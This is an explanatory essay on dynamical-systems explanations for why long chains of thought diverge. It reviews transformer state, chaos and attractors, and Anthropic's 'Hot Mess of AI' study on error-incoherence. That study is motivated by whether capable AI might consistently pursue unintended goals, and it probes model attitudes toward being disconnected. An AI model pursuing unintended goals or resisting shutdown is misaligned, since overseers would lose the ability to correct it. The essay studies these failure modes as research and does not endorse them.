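# Dynamical-systems accounts of why long chains of thought diverge

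## Text generation as a repeated update of a state

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models trained to reason write a chain of thought, intermediate text that can run to thousands of tokens, before giving an answer. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the model produces a long chain of thought by repeatedly applying one rule to its own output. Mathematicians call this an iterated map, and dynamical systems theory studies how such maps behave.

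Researchers have turned to dynamical-systems theory because two runs (complete generations, including reasoning and answer) on the same question can end differently, and because errors become less consistent from run to run as the reasoning gets longer. They have proposed several explanations. Small disturbances may grow, generation may settle into one of several stable patterns, or early mistakes may cause later ones. Hard questions may also simply produce both long reasoning and scattered answers. Comparing these explanations requires knowing what the rule updates at each step.

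### How a transformer produces a token

Most language models are transformers, and a small, old one illustrates the mechanism as well as a large, new one. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...* (Pakniyat, 2026) works through the arithmetic with the sizes of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token in the model's input starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. The vector then passes through 12 layers, each of which adds another vector to it. The result at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

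Each layer applies attention and then a small feed-forward network. Attention is the only operation that carries information from one token to another. From each token's hidden state, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. A mask hides later tokens, so information flows only forwards. GPT-2-small runs 12 of these attention computations in parallel in each layer, with vectors of 64 numbers. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to 768. A normalization step before each operation rescales the vector, which keeps the inputs from growing without limit.

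After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score. Sampling draws a token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores z and on a setting called the temperature T:

probability of token j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

If a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The highest-scoring token's probability rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

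### What the state is

The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, write this as a map from C_n to C_{n+1}, where C_n is the prompt plus every token generated so far. The model's weights stay fixed, so the rule is the same at every step and only the text changes.

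In dynamics, a state is everything about the present that the rule needs to determine what comes next. For a transformer, that is the whole prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens since. In practice, the model stores the keys and values of past tokens at every layer in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the latest token. Pakniyat proves that this gives exactly the same result as reprocessing the whole prefix. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the hidden states of earlier ones, so the cache and the incoming token together determine both the next scores and the next cache.

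The newest hidden vector yields the scores, but it is far too small to be the whole state. In GPT-2-small, that vector has 768 numbers, while the cache gains 18,432 numbers with every token (a key and a value of 768 numbers each, in 12 layers). After a thousand tokens, the cache holds more than 18 million numbers. Two prefixes could produce nearly the same final vector and still continue differently, because the next token will attend to different stored values.

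*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) defines the state as the full window of hidden states, but plots only the newest vector when showing a trajectory, the sequence of states that a run passes through. This simplification is reasonable, but two plotted trajectories can meet even when the full states are far apart.

An experiment by Johnson and colleagues illustrates how a partial record of the state can leave out information useful for prediction. They projected the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, onto a single direction associated with repetitive text, and fitted maps that predict the next value of this coordinate from the current one. Adding the value from one step earlier improved the predictions on separate test runs at all 14 temperatures they tried, by a median of 4.6%. If the current value had been a complete state, adding the earlier one should not have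 improved the predictions. A single coordinate is a much poorer summary than the whole vector, so the size of the improvement does not carry over to the vector, but any partial record of the state can have the same problem.

One awkward consequence of defining the state this way is that the state keeps growing. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long contexts, notes that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. This growth is peculiar to the transformer. State-space models, a rival design, carry a fixed-size state that summarises the whole prefix, as *Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026) describes. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that a growing context can never return to an earlier state, even when the text is stuck repeating one sentence. Descriptions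 of loops in generated text therefore refer only to the recent tokens.

Sampling also makes the map random. In the three-token example, two runs with exactly the same prefix would pick different tokens about 43% of the time at temperature 1 and about 21% of the time at temperature 0.5. Sampling alone can therefore make the runs diverge, without any small initial difference growing. To study the rule apart from this randomness, an experimenter can decode greedily or give both runs the same random numbers. Johnson and colleagues used the same random numbers as a control, and their repeated runs reproduced the original text exactly.

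Two runs can have slightly different hidden states and still pick the same token, because hidden states are continuous and tokens are discrete. For example, if the top two scores are 5 and 4, the top-two margin is 1, and a disturbance that shifts the difference between those scores by less than 1 doesn't change the greedy choice. If the disturbance affected only the final scores, it then has no effect on later steps, because the next step receives the token but not the scores.

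A disturbance that reaches the cache can survive. Jaca and colleagues added tiny random changes to the vectors of a prompt, then let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, continue by greedy decoding. At first the disturbed and undisturbed runs typically chose identical tokens and differed only in their hidden states, where the measured distance could even shrink for a while. A precise description of the state therefore includes the stored values as well as the words. In exact arithmetic the words of the prefix determine the cache completely, but hardware rounds numbers, so two runs can share every word so far and still be in slightly different states. Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that rounding, and the way a processor batches its requests, can be enough to make outputs diverge.

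### Motion across tokens and motion across layers

A transformer contains a second repeated process. To produce each token, it passes the hidden state through its layers, each taking the output of the layer below. Jaca and colleagues call this path a vertical trajectory. They call the path of the newest hidden state from token to token, at a fixed layer, a horizontal trajectory. Both are sequences of vectors in the same space and are easy to confuse. Pakniyat complains that papers applying control theory to language models routinely confuse them.

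Motion across layers is deterministic and short, between 6 and about 100 steps by Farid's count. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. Motion across tokens follows the same rule at every step, may involve chance, and can continue for as long as the text does. Each step across tokens includes a full pass through the layers.

A result about motion across layers is weak evidence about motion across tokens. Jaca and colleagues found that, within one step of generation, a disturbance to a single token grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Whether two chains of thought drift apart over five thousand tokens depends on which differences survive the choice of token and which stay in the cache, and growth across layers does not determine either. Explanations of why long reasoning diverges are mostly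 claims about motion across tokens, because longer reasoning adds tokens, not layers.

### Growth, contraction and chaos in two small maps

The vocabulary for such claims comes from much simpler systems. Two examples are the rule x → 4x(1−x), which sends any number between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range, and the rule x → 0.5x + 1. If each rule is applied repeatedly, starting once from 0.2 and once from 0.200001, the gap between the two sequences changes as follows:

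| Step | Gap under x → 4x(1−x) | Gap under x → 0.5x + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000005 |
| 5 | 0.000039 | 0.00000003 |
| 10 | 0.00091 | 0.000000001 |
| 11 | 0.0026 | less than a billionth |
| 12 | 0.00011 | less than a billionth |
| 15 | 0.0068 | less than a billionth |
| 20 | 0.79 | about a trillionth |

Under the first rule, the gap roughly doubles per step on average. After 20 steps, one sequence is at about 0.82 and the other at about 0.03, and knowing one value is almost no help in predicting the other. But the growth is very uneven. At the twelfth step, the gap shrinks more than twentyfold because both sequences happen to be near 0.5, where the curve 4x(1−x) is almost flat.

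The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two very close trajectories separate. Its estimate over K steps is the logarithm of the total factor by which a tiny gap has stretched, divided by K. For the first rule, the average settles at the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step, from almost every starting point. Farid gives the corollary that a gap of size δ reaches size one after about log(1/δ) divided by the exponent. For a gap of one millionth, that is 13.8/0.69, or about 20 steps. Starting a thousand times closer would add only about ten steps, so better precision does little to make such a system predictable.

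The second rule halves every gap at each step, however large the gap, so its exponent is the logarithm of one half, about −0.69. This shrinking of distances is called contraction. Starting from 0, the rule gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, which the rule leaves unchanged. The number 2 is an attractor, a state (or set of states) towards which nearby trajectories move. An attractor can also be a cycle. Under x → 3.3x(1−x), nearly every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to a sequence that ends up alternating between about 0.48 and 0.82.

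The basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it. Every number lies in the basin of 2 under x → 0.5x + 1, but many systems have several attractors, each with its own basin. One of Farid's examples is a valley with two low points, at −1 and 1. The rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, which moves downhill in modest steps, takes a start of 0.001 to 1 and a start of −0.001 to −1 within about 20 steps. The gap grows from 0.002 to 2, although the system has no chaos. Once the two trajectories have reached their attractors, a small disturbance to either one dies out. Two close starts that end far apart could therefore mean either that small gaps grow everywhere in the system or that the starts were on opposite sides of a boundary between basins.

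From here on, "chaos" means bounded, non-repeating motion under a deterministic rule, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. The rule x → 4x(1−x) produces such motion from almost every starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses the rule x → cx, where c is greater than 1, to show why the motion must be bounded. Neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially under this rule, but they also run off to infinity, and simple multiplication is not considered chaotic. The entry also reports that mathematicians and physicists have no agreed definition of chaos, and that the exponent strictly describes infinitely small gaps over infinitely long times. A finite gap must stop growing once it is as wide as the region the motion occupies, as the gap in the table has nearly done by step 20.

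Generated text fits this definition imperfectly. Sampling is random unless the experimenter fixes the random numbers. Greedy decoding is deterministic, but Pakniyat proves that it must eventually fall into a cycle if the model keeps only a limited number of recent tokens, because there are finitely many possible contexts and once one recurs, everything after it recurs too. Strictly, such a system cannot be chaotic. This limit matters little in practice, since GPT-2-small, with its limit of 1,024 tokens, has about 10^4814 possible contexts and could run for a very long time before repeating one. People also study chaos with the rule x → 4x(1−x) on computers, where it must eventually repeat because a computer stores only finitely many numbers. It is still reasonable to ask whether small differences grow over the length of a language model's real chain of thought, and how fast.

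"Divergence" between two runs may mean that their hidden states, words, or answers differ. Hidden states can differ even when the words are identical, and different words can lead to the same answer, so evidence for one kind of divergence is not necessarily evidence for another.

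## The finding that longer reasoning brings less consistent errors, and its simplest explanation

The claim that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer comes mainly from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. Such a system might consistently pursue a goal nobody intended, in which case it should make the same mistake on every run. Or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal, in which case its mistakes should differ from run to run. So they gave models the same questions many times and measured how much of the error varied between runs.

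The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They were current when the team ran the experiments in summer 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them. Two of the tasks were multiple-choice tests: GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge. In a third, SWE-bench, a model repairs real software and unit tests check the repair. A fourth used questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

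The team ran each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they drew ten different sets of example questions, placed each set before the real question to make a separate prompt, and ran each prompt three times. Two runs on the same question therefore often began from quite different text. In dynamical terms, their starting states were much further apart than the tiny disturbances that define a Lyapunov exponent, and their answers could differ because of the examples, the random sampling of tokens, or both.

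### How error-incoherence works

Statisticians often split a predictor's average error into squared bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual answers around that average. They usually produce the scatter by retraining the predictor. Hägele and colleagues keep the model fixed and produce it by running the model again. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

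error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The squared-error version is easiest to work by hand. If a question has four options and the right answer is A, the target is the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

Suppose the model picks A on half its runs and B on the other half. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), whose squared distance from the target is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. That is the squared bias. Each run also lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the average, so the variance is 0.5 and error-incoherence is 0.5. If the wrong answers instead spread evenly over B, C and D, the squared bias falls to 0.33, the variance rises to 0.67, and so does error-incoherence. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

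| Accuracy on the question | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | all on one option | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | spread evenly over three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 90% | all on one option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 10% | all on one option | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 25% (pure guessing) | spread evenly over three | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The rows for 90% and 10% accuracy have the same variance, because in both cases nine runs in ten agree and one differs. But their error-incoherence is 0.90 and 0.10 respectively. The measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can be high even when a model's runs nearly always agree.

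If a is the accuracy on a question and m is the chance that two wrong answers to it match, error-incoherence is (1 + a − m(1 − a)) / 2. It rises when accuracy rises or when wrong answers match less often. On a question with only two options, such as yes or no, wrong answers always match, so m is 1 and error-incoherence equals accuracy. For a group of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors, so questions with more error count for more.

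Hägele and colleagues' main multiple-choice results use a different error measure, based on the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. The team prompted Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to give a probability for each option. When a model gives only a letter, the other options have probability zero. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so the team replaces the zeros with about 10^−12. This choice changes the numbers a lot. If a model picks the right letter on 60% of runs and one wrong letter on the other 40%, the squared-error version gives 0.6 and the logarithmic version gives more than 0.99. With the percentages reversed, the two versions give 0.4 and about 0.67. The team found the same trends with both, so the direction of a trend is more informative than the level.

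On SWE-bench, they replaced the options with a list of unit tests, scored 1 for each test the repaired program passed, and split the squared error the same way.

None of these versions measures a distance between trajectories. Two runs can count as perfectly consistent if they reach the same answer letter through entirely different reasoning, and as inconsistent even if they share every word up to the last.

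### The results by length and by size

The team sorted the questions by a model's average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups, and computed error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with length in all the settings they tested, though at different rates. On SWE-bench, where length meant the number of actions, it started lowest and rose fastest for o3-mini, while for o4-mini it started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at each length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

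On GPQA, bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster. Because consistent mistakes also became more common, the finding can't be dismissed as the obvious result of harder tasks adding only random mistakes.

Some safety questions were open-ended and had no right answer, so the team could not measure bias. Instead, they converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the scatter of the vectors. With a few exceptions, the scatter also grew with reasoning length. In one multiple-choice example about being disconnected, which they picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run.

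Results by model size were less clear. The team grouped 5,700 MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy groups. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on harder questions and so made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest group, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. When the team fitted a statistical model to both factors, reasoning length had a much stronger effect than size. The larger Qwen3 models reasoned for about as long as the small ones, so size doesn't explain the length trend.

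They also tested averaging as a way to reduce the scatter. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities within groups of up to 32. The variance between groups fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias did not change. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.125 and error-incoherence to 0.2. Averaging independent runs has this effect regardless of why they differ, so the result is useful in practice but does not help choose between explanations.

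### A transformer trained to imitate an optimiser

Another experiment is closer to the small maps of dynamical-systems theory. Hägele and colleagues used an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts some numbers to make a quantity as small as possible. Theirs moved downhill in steps of fixed length on a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. They recorded 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, wrote every position and step as a string of digits and signs, and trained transformers of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position.

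In the test, each model produced its own path. It read the current position, wrote a step, and received the sum of the two as its next position, repeating this 2,048 times from each of 4,096 starting points. The model saw only the current position, so the state had a fixed size, unlike the growing prefix of a chain of thought. Decoding was greedy, so the variance comes entirely from the different starting points. It measures how widely the paths scatter when they should all be closing in on the bottom of the bowl.

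Error-incoherence rose steadily with the number of steps. Larger models followed the true path for longer and ended closer to the minimum, but increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. The smallest models eventually lost the path and stalled, which left them with less variance and a lower final error-incoherence. The team concludes that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

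The experiment shows that a greedy, fully deterministic model can produce errors that become more variance-dominated as it feeds its output back into itself. Question difficulty cannot be the reason, because the task is the same throughout. But unlike a chain of thought, the experiment involves no language, no memory of earlier steps, and no chance to go back and check. It also measures scatter between different starting points, while the main experiments measure scatter between attempts at one question, so the two curves have the same name and a similar shape but do not measure quite the same quantity.

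### The argument that language models are dynamical systems first

Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism behind their main finding, but they offer two reasons to expect it. One is that language models are dynamical systems before they are optimisers, and only training makes a model's trajectory head towards a goal. Among all possible dynamical systems, those that minimise a fixed quantity have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would almost surely not be one.

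A dynamical system can still be an optimiser, however. Repeatedly applying the rule x → 0.5x + 1 brings any starting number towards 2, and is the same as taking downhill steps on the curve (x − 2)²/2. The argument is that such rules are rare, and RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this proves too much. The post quotes Claude Opus 4.5 as answering that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet training produces them. The authors' side accepted this and replied that it was the point, since every useful property of a dynamical system takes work to instil. That is true, but it leaves the argument with no prediction about length, such as that a trained model's five-thousandth token should be less reliable than its five-hundredth.

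Their other reason does concern length, because variance usually accumulates along a path unless something corrects it. If every step adds independent noise with variance s², the total after n steps is n × s². If every step also halves the distance from the intended path, the total never exceeds about 1.33 × s², however long the path. Noise can therefore accumulate without chaos if nothing removes it. It would accumulate faster if small disturbances grew or mistakes caused further mistakes. Whether the variance in a chain of thought keeps growing or levels off depends on how well the model corrects itself, which can't be determined from the length trend alone.

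### The ordinary-uncertainty view

The trend may not need a dynamical-systems explanation. On the ordinary-uncertainty view, hard questions produce both long reasoning and scattered answers, and neither causes the other. For example, a model might read a question, assign probabilities to several answers, pick one at random according to those probabilities, and then write more when the probabilities are more evenly spread. Its error-incoherence would rise with reasoning length even though nothing it wrote after picking an answer made any difference.

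The way the measure adds up over a group of questions strengthens this explanation. Two groups of ten questions could differ only in reasoning length and in what the model knows. In the group with short reasoning, the model might always get nine questions right and always give the same wrong answer to the tenth. All the error would then come from one consistent mistake, so error-incoherence would be 0. (A wrong answer key would have the same effect, since the team assumes that the keys contain no errors.) In the group with long reasoning, the model might be right half the time on each question and spread its errors evenly over the wrong answers, which would make error-incoherence 0.67.

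Plenty of evidence links longer reasoning to harder questions. Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy falls as average reasoning length rises, and that models from different companies tend to reason longest about the same questions. They describe sorting by length as implicitly sorting by difficulty. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, pooled three models and found that the median chain of thought was longer for wrong answers than for right ones on all four benchmarks, by a factor of 1.33 to 4.79. However, the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

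The link between length and error doesn't depend on training a model to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how well output length separates right from wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is shorter than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means length doesn't help tell them apart. All eight model settings scored between 0.84 and 0.93, and Gemma 3 27B, which has no special training for reasoning, scored highest. Length here seems to reflect how much work a problem needs.

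The link between length and difficulty is looser elsewhere. On multiple-choice tests, Althoubi's scores ran from 0.52 to 0.80. GPQA's human-assigned difficulty labels did not predict how long the models in *The Hot Mess of AI* reasoned. *m2sv* (2026), a benchmark that has models match maps to street-level photographs, defined difficulty by how long people took on each item. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned longer on the harder items, but two small Qwen models with extra training on the task wrote about the same amount for all of them. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted MATH-500 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% in the third and fourth groups and dropped to 44% among the longest answers, while a Qwen3 model's accuracy was 84% on its longest answers, a few points below its peak. Length therefore tracks difficulty fairly well in some models and poorly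 in others. If the ordinary-uncertainty view is right, error-incoherence should show a weaker length trend where length tracks difficulty poorly. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Besides difficulty, the view has to assume that a model's answers to a hard question usually vary between attempts, rather than repeating the same mistake. A hard question may have one tempting wrong answer that the model picks every time, and error-incoherence is then 0. For a given pattern of wrong answers, the formula even gives a lower value when accuracy is lower. The assumption is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about the questions in these tests.

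Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models could state a probability for each option, which raises another difficulty. A model that was torn between A and B and reported 50% for each on every run would have no variance, and all of its error would count as bias. Variance appears only if the stated probabilities change from run to run. On the ordinary-uncertainty view, then, each run must resolve the model's uncertainty by committing to one line of reasoning and then report the outcome with some confidence, rather than simply report the uncertainty. Althoubi found a hint of this. In all four settings with reasoning switched on, greater confidence in the final answer had a negative weight as a predictor of being right, once other signals were taken into account. This confidence may reflect how firmly the chain of thought had already committed.

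### Comparing runs on the same question

Hägele and colleagues tried to control for question difficulty. For each question, they split the runs at the median reasoning length into a shorter half and a longer half. Both halves contain the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half for all the models on GPQA, and on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves.

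This result counts against the simplest form of the ordinary-uncertainty view, in which each question has a fixed difficulty that determines both how long the model reasons and how much its errors vary. If that were the full explanation, errors would vary as much among the shorter runs on a question as among the longer ones.

The shorter and longer halves can have similar average accuracy and still differ on individual questions. Suppose there are two questions, and on the shorter runs the model always gets one right and always gives the same wrong answer to the other. On the longer runs, it gets each question right half the time and gives the same wrong answer to it the rest of the time. Average accuracy is 50% in both halves, but error-incoherence is 0 in the shorter half, where runs always agree on the answer to a question, and 0.5 in the longer half, where they split between two answers.

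Splitting runs by length cannot show why the longer ones are less consistent, because nobody assigned the runs to be long or short. Length is an outcome of the run, just as the answer is, and anything that happens early in a run can affect both. Suppose a model stops when one answer looks good enough. Runs that hit on the obvious method finish quickly and agree with one another, while runs that start badly try several things, take longer, and reach various answers. In that case, the bad start causes both the extra length and the inconsistency, and the length itself does not make the answers less consistent.

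A published critique of the paper argues that, for many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a longer one can support more. Longer runs would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them. A model that loses consistency as it reasons would produce the same result, so the critic concludes that the experiments leave the explanation open. That seems right, because the split shows that something varies within a question but doesn't identify what it is.

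*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the best evidence that length is partly a symptom of difficulty. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions. In the raw samples, a model's longer runs were disproportionately its harder and more error-prone attempts, and for one small Qwen3 model the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. They then paired runs on the same question that followed the same plan, as judged by another language model, but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer run was only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. Some models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the longer run, apparently when the extra text contained checks.

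So writing more words to carry out a given plan does little harm. But Wang and Reid measured accuracy, which can stay constant while answers become more scattered. Matching the plans could also remove the divergence that a dynamical explanation is meant to account for. If a small early difference leads one run to a different plan, the two runs have diverged in the most important way, and the matching discards the pair.

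Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with the same confounding by generating 16 chains of thought per question and subtracting the question's average from each measurement. This removes whatever the runs on a question have in common, but not differences in how each attempt happened to go. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compared lengths within questions, and found that length mattered mainly on questions a model solved on some attempts but not others. On those questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct runs, and lower for both shorter and longer runs. On easy questions length hardly mattered, and on the hardest ones accuracy was low at every length. The questions with mixed results are also those where variance between runs can be large, so a within-question link between length and error-incoherence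 may come mostly from them.

Two details of the design add some doubt. Each half of the split has about 15 runs per question, but the team found that estimates stabilize at around 30. On GPQA, the ten sets of example questions may have affected both a run's length and its answer. SWE-bench shows the same pattern without varied examples, so differences in the examples are unlikely to fully explain it.

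### Changing how much a model reasons

Experimenters can avoid the problem that reasoning length is an outcome by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. Hägele and colleagues did this with the reasoning budgets that AI companies let users choose (low, medium or high for the OpenAI models, and 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4). Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA. They also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence from naturally short to naturally long runs.

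If every additional token made answers more scattered, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget makes a model better at backtracking and correcting itself, but the researchers could not check this because the companies do not publish how budgets work. As a rough substitute, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering. On GPQA, this count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, more frequent use of the word went with higher error-incoherence, which is not what we would expect if reconsidering usually helped.

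Althoubi's main experiment made a larger change by turning the chain of thought on or off in Qwen3, which allows this without changing the weights. Althoubi ran two sizes of the model eight times on each problem in five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On GPQA's hardest subset, the 8-billion-parameter model's match rate rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Because reasoning also makes a model more accurate, the model gets different problems wrong in the two settings, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems it got wrong at least twice in each setting. The match rate was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

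This rate is an estimate of m in the formula for error-incoherence. At 50% accuracy, a rise in m from 0.65 to 0.77 would lower error-incoherence from about 0.59 to 0.56. Higher accuracy raises error-incoherence, so the result does not show that reasoning reduces it overall. It does show that a model's wrong answers can become more alike after thousands of extra steps of feeding its output back in. If runs generally drifted apart with nothing to pull them back together, we would expect the wrong answers to become less alike.

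Pushing a model past the point where it would have stopped seems to make its answers more varied and less accurate. Althoubi and Hägele and colleagues both discuss a 2025 study in which Ghosal and colleagues found this effect after inserting words such as "Wait" to force models to continue. Hägele and colleagues caution that inserted words may not reproduce what happens when a model overthinks on its own. A budget set in advance, a switch, and a forced continuation all change more than the number of tokens, and their differing results suggest that this number matters less than what the model does with the tokens.

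The cleanest test would add text with no new information and check whether the answers become less consistent. *U-Space* comes close by lengthening a chain of thought without adding anything that should change the model's certainty, then measuring how various estimates of uncertainty change. But it keeps the answer fixed, so it doesn't test whether the answers stay consistent.

### Other criticisms, and what the authors changed

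Most of RobertM's post is about how Hägele and colleagues presented their results. The original versions used the term "incoherence", which readers would naturally take to mean muddled or self-defeating behaviour, but the measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which scores close to 1 although it hardly ever errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent.

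The post also disputes the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". By RobertM's count, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU and GPQA questions. The authors' side replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons by size do show a rise. These are the imitation optimiser and a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. RobertM doesn't consider the survey serious evidence, and it is certainly weak evidence about language models. RobertM also objects that the small models in the optimiser experiment were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias doesn't show what a capable system with the wrong goal would do.

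These criticisms don't undermine the finding about length. RobertM writes that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length, and criticizes its claims about model size and future AI.

The authors' side first replied under the critique, conceding that the word had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. They distinguished this from two other things people might mean by coherence: making few errors, and making errors that agree with one another within a single run. The team then revised its blog post. In the current version, Hägele and colleagues mostly write "error incoherence", call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and include a paragraph on the method's limits. They also now say that language models are "natively" dynamical systems. The paper changed less.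 In the listing of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* describes models as becoming more incoherent as they reason, while the current version describes their failures that way. Both versions include the statement about larger models and the prediction that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents.

Another critic accepts the finding but argues that a single number fails to distinguish at least three kinds of failure. A model may read something important early on and lose track of it thousands of tokens later. It may never look for information it could easily have found. Or it may have everything it needs and still weigh it wrongly. The critic expects the first kind to dominate in long runs and proposes repeating the important information just before the decision to see whether the failure goes away. The critique offers no data, so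 this remains a guess. But the same objection applies to the dynamical explanations. Runs that diverged because of a tiny early difference, runs that each made a separate mistake, and runs that were undecided from the start could all end in the same mix of answer letters. Telling them apart requires examining when the runs separate and by how much.

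## Measuring how far two runs have separated

Experimenters measure when and how quickly two runs separate by making a small change to one run and comparing the result with the unchanged version. Comparing only final answers is too coarse, because the runs may differ for thousands of tokens before either reaches an answer. Experimenters therefore need to record the tokens and hidden states along the way and compute a distance between the two records. Every distance in use misses some real differences and exaggerates others.

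### The disturbance procedure

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a base run and save its tokens.
2. Change one thing: the vectors that represent the prompt, a word in the prompt, the numerical precision or the random seed.
3. Generate again, keeping the weights, temperature, hardware and everything else the same.
4. Record the hidden state of each new token in both runs, at the same layer.
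5. Compare the two records, then repeat with other disturbances and other prompts, because a single pair may be unusual.

Rerunning the base prompt unchanged also helps. If the hidden states still differ, rounding on the hardware is already disturbing the runs.

Adding noise to the prompt's vectors lets the experimenter set the size of the disturbance. Jaca and colleagues used sizes of 0.00035 and 0.0004, and they explain why the usable range is narrow. A much smaller disturbance would be indistinguishable from rounding, because the 16-bit numbers in their setup are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1. A much larger one would change the first generated token, and the experiment would then compare two unrelated prompts. The sizes they used are slightly below the 0.0005 spacing. The sizes and the spacing refer to different vectors, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but rounding may account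 for some of what they measured.

Changing words disturbs a prompt in a way that a real user might. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, swapped two randomly chosen words in each of 1,000 prompts, ten times per prompt, and had the models write 1,000 tokens from each version. However, a swap can change the meaning of a sentence, and the experimenter can't make the swap ten times smaller to see whether its effect shrinks too.

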